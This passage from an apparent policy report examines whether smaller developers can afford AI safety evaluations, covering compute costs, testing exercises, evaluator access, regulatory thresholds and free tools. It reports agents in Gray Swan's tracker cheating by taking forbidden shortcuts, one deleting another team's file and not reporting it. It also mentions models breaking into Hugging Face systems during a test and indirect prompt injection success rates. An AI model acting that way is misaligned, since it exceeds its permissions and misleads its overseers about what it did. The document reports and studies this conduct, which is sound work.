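A bigger gap is that the sample contains only finished projects. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that 5 per cent of Africa's AI talent has the computing power it needs. A team that gave up for lack of compute would probably not have published a paper.

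### Cheap hardware in Kampala and Barcelona

Some of the teams that did finish needed very little hardware. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, wanted to know how many hours of recorded speech a developer needs to build a usable speech recogniser for an African language. In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025) started with OpenAI's Whisper model, which had a word error rate of 44 per cent in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. They trained eight versions on different amounts of speech. Fifty hours cut the error rate to 12.5 per cent, and the full 1,400 hours cut it to 7.1 per cent.

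Adan and colleagues put the computing for this study at about 20 GPU-hours (hours on one high-end graphics chip). That figure seems to cover only the longest single run, which took 20.9 hours. The training times that Akera and colleagues list for the eight versions add up to about 86 hours, and testing took another 27. At $2.50 an hour, the rental price assumed earlier for an H100, the total would be about $280. Failed attempts and the separate model for Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, would add to that, but a small grant could still cover it.

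Of 2,187 Kikuyu recordings that the model transcribed badly, an automatic check attributed 39 per cent to noisy or unclear reference transcripts, the human-made versions used to mark the model. That share is probably too high, because the check also flagged any very short transcript with a high error rate. It left nearly half of the failures unexplained. Even so, some of the apparent errors were in the reference transcripts, and only a Kikuyu speaker with time to listen can correct those, which suggests that more money for this work would help.

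The fetal ultrasound study needed even less equipment and did all its computing on one Nvidia GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card for computer games. Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues (2023), in *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings*, trained a model on scans from 1,792 patients in Spain to recognise which part of the fetus an image shows. Hospitals in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda supplied scans from about 25 patients each. After the researchers retrained the last four layers on a few local images, the model performed almost perfectly at every African site. Scans from four to six patients per site gave most of the benefit.

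According to Adan and colleagues, the paper credits ten co-authors at African institutions with collecting images and none with design or analysis. They conclude that hardware was not the barrier, and that the African sites lacked a combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation. Another graphics card would not have changed who designed the study, but a lack of expertise seems the least convincing part of their explanation. The African co-authors' affiliations include a medical image processing centre at Nile University in Egypt, the research division of a company in Cairo and an electrical engineering department in Algeria. The Spanish scans were free to download, so a team in Cairo could probably have trained the same model.

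### Kenya and Canada in the joint exercises

African projects might depend on others simply because they lack money. To check this, Adan and colleagues coded the roles of ten members, most from rich countries, of an international network of government AI safety institutes. The network published three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025.

Singapore and the United Kingdom led and ran models in all three exercises. The United States and Japan each led and ran models in one. Australia ran models in two exercises without leading either, and France, South Korea and the European Union's AI Office did so in one. The EU office ran tests that others had designed, which none of the African projects did. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs.

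Kenya's role grew during 2025. In the multilingual exercise in February, its staff marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the agent exercise in July, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, such as phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools an agent would use. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that Singapore ran the July tests on its own platform, Moonshot, supplied the marking guides and led the analysis. France, South Korea and Australia ran models and helped to shape the exercise, but did not lead it.

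Ten tasks are only about 6 per cent of the 156 that each agent faced in each language. But the participants translated the task set into eight languages, so agents were also tested in Japanese and French on what Kenya considered a risk. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to rerun or reuse the tests.

A formal right may matter less than it seems for the earlier exercise. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network tested two open-weight models and released the test data and measures through Moonshot, which is open source. Anyone with suitable chips and a few engineers could repeat much of the work. One of the two agents tested in July 2025 was a closed model, so Kenya would need its owner's permission to repeat that test.

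National income does not explain well who runs the models, because Canada is a rich country and the reports record no Canadian model runs. Canadian staff translated, marked and analysed material in Cantonese and Farsi. It is unclear from the documents whether Canada or Kenya wanted a larger role. Either may have agreed to specialise in languages, and ten institutes running identical tests would waste effort. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

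Canada's work also shows why a tester needs some say in the design. One prompt in the multilingual exercise concerned copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so the prompt did not test misuse there. A model could lose marks for helping with something legal.

For future exercises, Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead the work on at least one category of harm, including the scoring, and receive compute and model access directly. They also want participants to keep the datasets and tools they helped build. The leading institutes would lose some time and convenience, but a country could then test a new model without waiting for the next exercise.

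### Automated marking in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili

Two models marked the agents' work in the July exercise, and people then marked it independently. The models disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, across most types of risk. In Kiswahili, the better of the two disagreed on 37.7 per cent of tasks and the other on 41.6 per cent. (The report's summary gives a maximum of about 36 per cent for the better model in any language, so these figures are approximate.)

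Language was only part of the problem. One marking model officially supported only English, but the weaker of the two agents also often switched into English, or asked for more information when it should have refused, and its behaviour was hard to classify. On the fraud tasks in Kiswahili, one marker disagreed with people on 22 per cent of the stronger agent's rollouts and 53 per cent of the weaker agent's. Missing files in the simulated tools also caused confusion.

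Adan and colleagues observe that the marking was worst in the languages of participants with the least control over the tools, although they don't claim that one caused the other. The multilingual exercise makes this pattern less convincing, because its automated marker disagreed with people most often in Japanese, at 18.9 per cent, although Japan had helped to lead the exercise. Telugu was next at 15 per cent, and Kiswahili was below 5 per cent. An automated marker may therefore mark written answers in a language quite accurately and still mark agents working in that language poorly.

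The marking models tended to be more lenient than people, except in Mandarin, so a small company that trusted them would usually think its product safer than it was. Kenya's institute recommended paying for annotators fluent in Kiswahili. If the company in the earlier $4,361 budget worked in Kiswahili and had someone read all 300 of its agent rollouts, at ten minutes each, the reading would take 50 hours. It would cost $3,000 at $60 an hour or $750 at $15 an hour, both more than the $552 cost of running the tests.

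### Money and labour in small evaluations

The team that built AI4Math, a mathematics benchmark written in Spanish, wrote 105 university-level problems with worked solutions and used them to compare several language models. It reported direct costs of about $2,040. Of this, $1,750 was prize money for a hackathon to create the problems, and only $290 was spent on computing, mostly queries to commercial models.

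These figures exclude salaries. The team estimated that about three full-time staff could repeat the project in three to four months, or nine to twelve person-months. At 160 hours a month, the labour would cost $86,400 to $115,200 at $60 an hour, or $21,600 to $28,800 at $15 an hour. Even at the lower rate, computing would be about 1 per cent of the total.

Money still mattered, because somebody had to pay those people or let them work on the project. But free computing credits, which several of the African projects received, would have saved the AI4Math team at most $290. Credits are worth much more for agent evaluations, where a single run can cost hundreds of dollars. The team tested mathematical ability, which is easier to mark than safety because each problem has one correct answer.

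The team reduced the computing required by measuring how many runs it needed. Averaging two runs removed most of the instability in the rankings, and a third added only a little precision. A developer looking for a rare safety failure would need many more runs.

For *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Gaikwad, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, tested an open-weight model with harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The test took about two hours on one laptop and needed almost no labour, because one program translated the requests and a small guard model marked the answers. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English, but 35 to the 375 in the other languages, or 9.3 per cent.

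This is weak evidence about any particular language. No Yoruba speaker checked the six answers behind the 24 per cent rate the study reports for one group of Yoruba requests. The significance test also treated the 375 answers as separate observations, although they came from the same 75 requests in five translations. Gaikwad chose the test, ran it and published it without asking anyone, which counts as highly independent under the rules that Adan and colleagues use, but this independence did not make the marking reliable.

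Gaikwad also wants testers from many places for a reason unrelated to treating them fairly. An automated attacker can search a fixed list of harms faster than any person, but it is unlikely to find harms missing from the list. The example from medicine is the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated it mostly on light-skinned people, and more tests on that group would not have revealed that it missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

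### Where experienced evaluators work

People who can design a sound test and recognise when a model is behaving deceptively during it are harder to find than laptops. Nobody seems to have counted how many people can do this work, but some of the best-known evaluators work closely with the largest developers.

In October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's, including company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. They will publish their findings. Anthropic can't veto the findings but can require METR's staff to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and it was in early talks with Hugging Face.

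According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has also supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, including benchmarks from METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot earlier that year in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine its most capable in-house model.

This resembles the complaint about doctors who settled in capital cities in that METR appears at one rich company after another, but nothing in these accounts shows that a smaller developer lost a tester as a result. Six people is a small number, and METR already specialised in frontier models, so its staff would probably not have tested a local bank's chatbot.

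The funding is a closer parallel. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic does not pay METR for the work. METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and relies on individuals, charities and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Charitable and public money therefore pays to examine a company that expects to sell shares at a valuation above $2 trillion. METR has good reason to refuse company money, because an examiner funded by a company has a motive to please it.

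Even so, METR's position is not secure. A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and was too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Under the coding rules for the African projects, METR's work at Anthropic would count as partly independent at best, the same level as Uhura and AfroBench. METR's published right to report without a veto does protect it, but Anthropic still owns the laptops and the models.

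Testers elsewhere have less time and access. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers described the same short deadlines and query limits as Charnock and colleagues had, and that several testers often had to share one connection. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blamed this on companies giving access voluntarily, which means "you have to stay on their good side". If Chan is right, training more evaluators would not be enough, because they would be waiting for the same limited access.

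Some tests are also expensive for reasons that have little to do with compute. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal said the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Few smaller developers will need this test, but working on it takes time from people who could help them with simpler ones.

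The case for concentrating testers at the frontier labs is that the gravest dangers may appear there first. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued that a capable model with harmful aims would cause damage during training or internal testing, before its release. That July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test, so a tester who waited for the public release would have been too late. Smaller developers who build on these models also benefit from this testing.

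This is a good argument about where to send people who can examine the most capable models, but it is less useful to the customers of companies that build their own products on those models. Miriam Vogel, head of the nonprofit EqualAI, told Axios that most people encounter AI through banks, news organisations and other businesses that deploy it. A bank in Nairobi can't learn from a report on Anthropic's internal safety practices whether its own assistant reveals account numbers when a customer writes in Kiswahili.

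The bank also needs an engineer to run the test and a Kiswahili speaker who knows how local fraud works and has time to read the assistant's answers. Anthropic and OpenAI may compete with the bank for the engineer, but nothing in their arrangements with evaluators suggests they are competing for the Kiswahili speaker.

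## Surveys and document reviews: what smaller developers do and what the law asks of them

Nobody can count safety tests directly, because a developer such as a bank could test its assistant thoroughly and publish nothing. Researchers can instead count published results or ask developers what they do and why. Some smaller developers report less about harmful content than the large labs do, but published results are a poor guide to who tests.

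### What developers publish

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined what developers published with 186 model releases, along with 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. They scored the reports from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject if it left it out, 1 if it only gave an assurance (for example, that the company checks for bias), 2 if it gave a benchmark result with little explanation, and 3 if it gave a result with enough detail to interpret.

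Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' reports 2.64. The comparison favours the outsiders, because an academic paper about bias is written to explain a test of bias, while a release report has to cover a whole product. The search also included only peer-reviewed academic papers, whose authors had already had to explain their methods to reviewers.

Reports published at release averaged 0.77 for universities, 0.56 for companies, 0.56 for non-profits and 0.36 for government bodies. These differences are modest and don't match differences in wealth, since companies generally have more money than universities. The quarterly figures for all 186 releases average 0.56, so the overall figure of 0.77 for developers presumably includes reports they published later.

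Some of the scores for individual developers are more revealing.

| Developer | Sensitive content | Environmental cost | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.75 | 2.75 | 1.18 |
| BigScience, a research collaboration | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| EleutherAI, a non-profit | 0.00 | 1.25 | 0.61 |
| Ai2, a non-profit | 0.83 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
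| Anthropic | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Mistral, a French company | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

EleutherAI scores higher overall than Anthropic, and BigScience higher than OpenAI. Much of their lead comes from environmental reporting, which has little to do with whether a model is safe to use. On sensitive content, the subject closest to what safety tools check, the four large American companies scored between 1.29 and 2.00, while the three non-commercial groups scored between 0 and 0.83. Money doesn't fully explain this gap, since Cohere, a much smaller company than Google, scored 1.67, and the Chinese developer Z.ai 1.43.

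The review probably understates what the frontier labs do. It left out tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, so a lab that published a long report on them did not raise its score. Some of the researchers had also worked on models in the sample. Hugging Face and EleutherAI both had staff among the authors but scored only 0.43 and 0.61, so there is little sign of favouritism.

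Most smaller developers are missing from the study by Reuel and colleagues, which is a bigger problem for the question of how they fare. The researchers studied general-purpose models and excluded those adapted for a particular use. They found candidates through leaderboards and similar lists, which favour well-known models. A clinic that adapts an open-weight model, or a shop that builds on a hosted one, could not appear in the data.

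Reporting also fell at companies that could easily afford it. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its OPT, LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2 models, but only vague mentions for its most recent release in the review. Reporting by Google and Anthropic declined similarly. Across all developers, the average fell from 1.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.28 for the 22 released in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.66 in the next quarter. Changes in the mix of developers may explain part of the overall fall, but not the declines within individual companies.

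### The reasons developers give

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers in September 2025. One, at a company, said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company played down bias in the current political climate. Another said companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. In these cases the developer may well have the results, or could get them cheaply, and has chosen not to publish them.

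Other obstacles seem more typical of small organisations. One interviewee from a non-profit mentioned lacking research staff for this work. A company interviewee complained that most of the seven subjects have no good tests, and that such tests take a long time to design. Another company interviewee guessed, as an outsider, that non-profits "have less resources, hence they do not evaluate that widely".

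The embarrassing answers deserve more weight than the others, because few people would invent a story in which their own employer plays down bias. A shortage of staff may be real, but it is also an excuse almost anyone can give. The interviews can show that an obstacle exists somewhere, but not how common it is, because they covered ten people, few of them from small organisations or from outside Europe and North America.

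*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also lists cost and organisational capacity, along with distribution and integration, as barriers that can delay or prevent adoption of a security measure even when a technical fix exists. It draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. The participants rated a free, open collection of trusted tools and guidance as the most cost-effective proposal, followed by specifications for top-level red-teaming. Several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, so the first choice is more persuasive than the second. But the participants were senior people discussing security across the whole field, and hardly any of them would have known what a five-person company does before it releases a chatbot.

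Smaller developers also get less testing from outsiders. Reuel and colleagues found that third parties mostly examine popular American and Chinese models. That makes sense if the aim is to protect as many users as possible, but it means that Google gets many free examinations of its models, while the maker of a little-known model may have to do all its own testing.

None of this establishes that smaller developers test less. To find out, someone would have to sample small firms and ask to see their test records, including those of unpublished tests.

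### Well-funded companies with very different results

If money decided how safe a model was, models from the same rich company should at least behave similarly. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, and it includes a relevant test of cheating. Agents work through 25 ordinary tasks, and Gray Swan records how often they take a forbidden shortcut. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

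OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, so the worst Google model cheated almost eight times as often as the best. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent. The margins of error are wide (1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5), but not nearly wide enough to explain the range at Google.

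A rich company can therefore release a model that cheats in most runs. But a company's total wealth is weak evidence of how much it spent on making one model behave, and the companies do not publish that figure. Gemini 3.8 Flash is also older than Neon, and Google may have learned something in between. We can't tell from the cheating rates whether the difference comes from effort, method or priorities.

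The tracker is even less informative about developers with little money, because none of the 20 models in the cheating test seems to come from one. Four had open weights, and their cheating rates ran from 16.6 to 44.1 per cent. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, these four included models from Z.ai, Moonshot and Nvidia, one of the richest companies in the world. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates, so a developer may still need a lot of money to get a very low rate, even though money doesn't guarantee one.

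The models' ranking also changes with the type of danger. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time. A small company choosing a model to build on would have to know which of these failures mattered more for its product.

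Gray Swan publishes the results for free and says it pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private tests to AI developers. It keeps the test questions secret so that they don't end up in training data. A small developer can look up the score of a supplier's model, but because the questions are secret, it can't run the same test on its own product.

### Which developers the safety laws cover

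Safety laws could worsen the position of smaller developers if they required tests that only large companies could afford. The main laws avoid this mostly by setting a threshold for training compute, measured in arithmetic operations. California and New York add a revenue threshold.

The European Union's AI Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. European Commission guidance treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than about 10²³ operations and it can generate text, images or video. The provider of such a model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider also has to evaluate the model, attack it in tests, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

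California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. All of them must publish some information when they release a model and report critical safety incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a full safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of $100 million in compute spending. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold. The act's duties begin in January 2027.

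The table converts these thresholds into dollar costs, using the same chip speed (4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second) and rental price ($2.50 an hour) as the autoencoder estimate.

| Threshold | Operations | Computing cost | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | $174,000 | None |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | $17 million | None |
| California, full duties | 10²⁶ | $174 million | Above $500 million |
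| New York | 10²⁶ | $174 million | Above $500 million |

A company that adapts an open-weight model is far below all of these. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations and costs about $8. Under the Commission's guidance, a company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the company would need to train on 50,000 times as many tokens to reach that threshold.

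A start-up that trains its own model can reach the EU's lowest compute threshold, which a 3-billion-parameter model trained on six trillion tokens would just pass. The start-up would then have paperwork to do, but the duty to run safety evaluations begins at a hundred times that threshold. Developers that release a model under a free and open licence are excused some of the paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk.

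The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, whose safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Small firms that provide such models can ask the EU's AI Office for help with that chapter. But the Act has no revenue test, so a start-up that had spent $17 million on compute would have to evaluate its model even if it had no customers. California's fullest duties do depend on revenue, so a start-up with billions from investors and no sales would escape them, although it could easily afford them.

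### What compliance costs

Being small protects a developer less under another part of the AI Act, which covers "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking. A five-person firm that sells software for sorting job applications falls under these rules however little compute it uses.

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together that is 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value, which most firms could absorb. But a study for the Commission estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, which is more than the example system is worth. Both estimates predate the final text of the law, so they are only a rough guide to the costs.

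The cost of a quality management system rises much less with sales than a fee per product would, so it is harder on a company with one product than on a company that can spread it across a hundred. The Act therefore lets firms with fewer than ten employees use a simplified system. Small and medium-sized firms can file shorter technical documentation and get priority access to official schemes for testing products under supervision.

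Small companies also face lower maximum fines. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A small firm with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €60,000. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending several of these concessions to somewhat larger firms and delaying the high-risk duties.

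Companies above the American revenue threshold of $500 million have much less reason to complain. If one of them hired ten people for this work at $300,000 each, the $3 million would be at most 0.6 per cent of its revenue.

Reuel and colleagues warn that stricter reporting rules could disproportionately burden smaller developers and organisations in poorer countries, and suggest shared public infrastructure to lower the cost. The EU's experience with high-risk systems supports the concern about fixed costs. A free template would help a small firm write its documentation, but someone there would still need to know the product well enough to fill it in.

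### The argument over "regulatory capture"

These thresholds are central to a dispute about who benefits from safety law. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies who have access like an employee's, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would be a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). Governments might also gain the power to block training or releases.

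David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. In October, he had criticized a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treated models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, which Sacks argued would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

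Sacks is right that a fixed compute threshold will cover smaller companies over time. Few start-ups would reach it today, at a cost of $17 million. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same training run would cost about $4 million after four years, and many more could afford it. Lawmakers could fix this by raising the threshold regularly or by adding a revenue test, as California did, without abandoning the rest of the bill.

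Some people who support regulation also suspect the motives of the AI companies asking for it. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the question of whether the companies wanted to protect their market position and block new competitors. Karpf (2026) wants regulation, but pointed out in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought that President Trump was foolish to reject regulation, but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not be left to design it.

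What the companies choose to spell out offers some evidence for this worry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a framework OpenAI published in June specified preemption, by which federal law would override state laws, far more fully than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the bodies that would assess the models. Preemption would relieve companies of state laws at once. The thresholds that decide whether a start-up has to comply were among the parts left for others to work out.

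Amodei, however, has long argued for sparing smaller companies. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, notes that Amodei repeatedly calls for fewer hurdles for young companies that are not at the frontier. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of capture. The November proposals would also restrict Anthropic, and a pause before using a new model for research would most hurt the company with the best model. Such restrictions fit poorly with a plan to crush competitors, although a pause that applied to everyone could also keep the leaders in front.

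Other large companies were sympathetic, at least in public. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic, but VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported the next day that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had pleaded for strict limits too. Their agreement is compatible with either explanation, since the largest companies may all be worried and may also all gain from rules that a new rival would struggle to meet.

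Sacks would rather make companies pay for the harm their products cause (product liability) than require approval in advance. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that Europe has already chosen strict liability, with rules that start on 9 December 2026. Liability is not obviously better for small firms. A start-up would save the cost of seeking approval, but one large claim could bankrupt it, while Google could pay and carry on. An insurer would also probably ask for test results before covering the start-up.

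For most smaller developers, the motive behind the proposals matters less than two practical effects. First, if ten companies each had to take in six evaluators, as Anthropic has from METR, they would need 60 people from a small profession, and testing might become more expensive for everyone else. Second, a government that could block the release of a dangerous model could also block one with open weights, so a start-up exempt from every duty in the law might still lose the next version of the model its product depends on.

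## Experiments and usage records: how safety tools reach smaller developers

Exempting a small developer from safety tests does not give it the means to run them. A developer that cannot build its own tools can download published ones, rely on the safeguards that come with the model it builds on, or use tests that somebody else runs. Download records show that the free tools are downloaded often, and experiments show how accurate some of them are. There is much less evidence about what happens when small companies use them.

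### Tools anyone can download

The AI Security Institute released Inspect in May 2024. According to UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), the tool runs on any operating system with Python 3.10 or later. An ordinary computer is therefore enough to test a hosted model, but a developer that runs its own model also needs a graphics chip.

The LM Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit EleutherAI, runs simpler tests in which a model answers a fixed list of questions. It works with commercial models, local models and adapters, which are small add-ons that change a model's behaviour without altering its original weights. Many companies use adapters to adapt open-weight models because it is cheap.

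In October 2025, Anthropic published Petri, a tool that tests models for tendencies such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. An "auditor" model simulates a situation and talks to the model under test, then a "judge" model scores the conversation. The developer doesn't have to write test questions, but it must pay to run the auditor and the judge as well as its own model. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* added 70 scenarios in January 2026. The third version, released in May, has an add-on that runs the audit with a product's real instructions and scaffold, which should suit companies that build on hosted models.

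Interpretability tools are also easy to access for models that already have autoencoders. Neuronpedia, the website that displays their features, has been open source since 2025.

| Tool | Purpose | First published | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM Evaluation Harness | Standard lists of questions | 2021 | New version in May 2026, still active in November |
| HELM | Standard tests and public leaderboards | 2022 | Volunteers only since June 2026 |
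| Inspect | Evaluations, including agent tests | May 2024 | Frequent new versions in 2026 |
| Petri | Automated audits of behaviour | October 2025 | Third version in May 2026, now run by Meridian Labs |

The Alma-Ata delegates wanted technology that people could maintain, and free software can fall short of that standard when its developers stop working on it. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers fix bugs when they have time, but nobody adds features or new leaderboard results. Some tests may stop working when model providers change or withdraw their services. A company that built its testing around HELM would have to make its own repairs or learn another framework.

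Even a well-maintained tool can give wrong scores. *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) describes a long list of faults fixed in the May version of the harness. The software had been leaving out the body of the question in RACE, a reading test, and corrupting answers that contained brackets in GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Some settings for reasoning models had failed without warning. A developer using the older version would still have received a score, and an inexperienced one might well have believed it.

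Volunteers found and fixed many of these faults because the code is open. The contributors include people at IBM, Charles University in Prague and Shinhan Securities, a South Korean brokerage, so some of the people who can repair the tool work outside the frontier labs.

### What download counts leave out

People and machines have downloaded Inspect about 115.5 million times, including 3.7 million times in one 30-day period, according to pepy.tech's download-tracking page, *inspect-ai*. PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to inspect-ai* lists about 456,000 downloads a month for the companion collection of ready-made evaluations.

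These download figures don't measure the number of users. Many software teams have a server that reinstalls every package each time somebody changes the code. A team that did this 200 times a day would add 6,000 downloads a month, perhaps without running a single evaluation. Other organisations keep a complete copy of the public package library and download every new version automatically. PyPI Stats leaves these downloads out of its detailed breakdowns because they don't represent end users. The figures can also undercount users, since a hundred employees may install Inspect from their company's copy without adding to the public count.

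Documented users are better evidence, but few of them are small companies. Other governments use Inspect, and METR has built its own testing platform on it. The AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. EleutherAI's *A framework for evaluating language models* says that hundreds of papers and dozens of organisations have used the harness. It names Nvidia and Cohere, along with smaller groups such as Nous Research and BigScience. The list is old, since it still includes Mosaic ML, which Databricks bought in 2023.

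A user also has to choose a relevant test and interpret the result. According to EvalEval's *Evaluation Harness and Tutorials*, many benchmarks are underused because they are complicated to run and have little accessible guidance. The project is writing tutorials to help. Contreras says most AI development teams have no dedicated safety expertise. Contreras's company sells software to such teams, but the claim fits what non-profit developers told Reuel and colleagues about their lack of staff.

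A better usage record would follow a sample of small companies after they downloaded a tool, but no such study seems to exist. It would count how many companies finished a test, how many noticed when a test was faulty, and how many changed their product as a result.

### Small guard models against large ones

The experimental evidence on guard models is better, because researchers can give several of them the same messages and compare the results. The usual measure is F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful messages a guard flags with the share of flagged messages that are harmful. If a test has 100 harmful messages and a guard flags 100 messages, 80 of them harmful, its F1 is 80.

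Most guards are language models that write a verdict one token at a time. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller guard that reads a message together with a list of possible labels and scores all the labels at once. It has 0.3 billion parameters, which take up about 0.6 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it would fit on almost any laptop.

On five tests of harmful prompts, GLiGuard averaged 87.7, while the best of six guards with 7 to 27 billion parameters averaged 89.4. On four tests of harmful responses, it averaged 82.7, compared with 84.1 for the best. It checked a short text in 26 milliseconds on an A100 chip, while Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 426 milliseconds.

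The developer ran these tests itself, and the speed advantage may be smaller elsewhere. In the same tests, the 4-billion version of Qwen3Guard was no faster than the 8-billion version, so something other than size was probably slowing both down. Measurements of the same guard also vary widely. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 29 milliseconds per check for Llama Guard 3, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, while *BabelSafe* (2026) reports 111.

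GLiGuard is clearly weaker than WildGuard at distinguishing harmful requests from innocent ones that resemble them. On XSTest, which mixes the two, GLiGuard scored 74.3, while WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters, scored 94.7. Zaratiana and colleagues found that GLiGuard sometimes reacts to superficial cues, so a company using it might block a reply about how to kill a frozen computer program.

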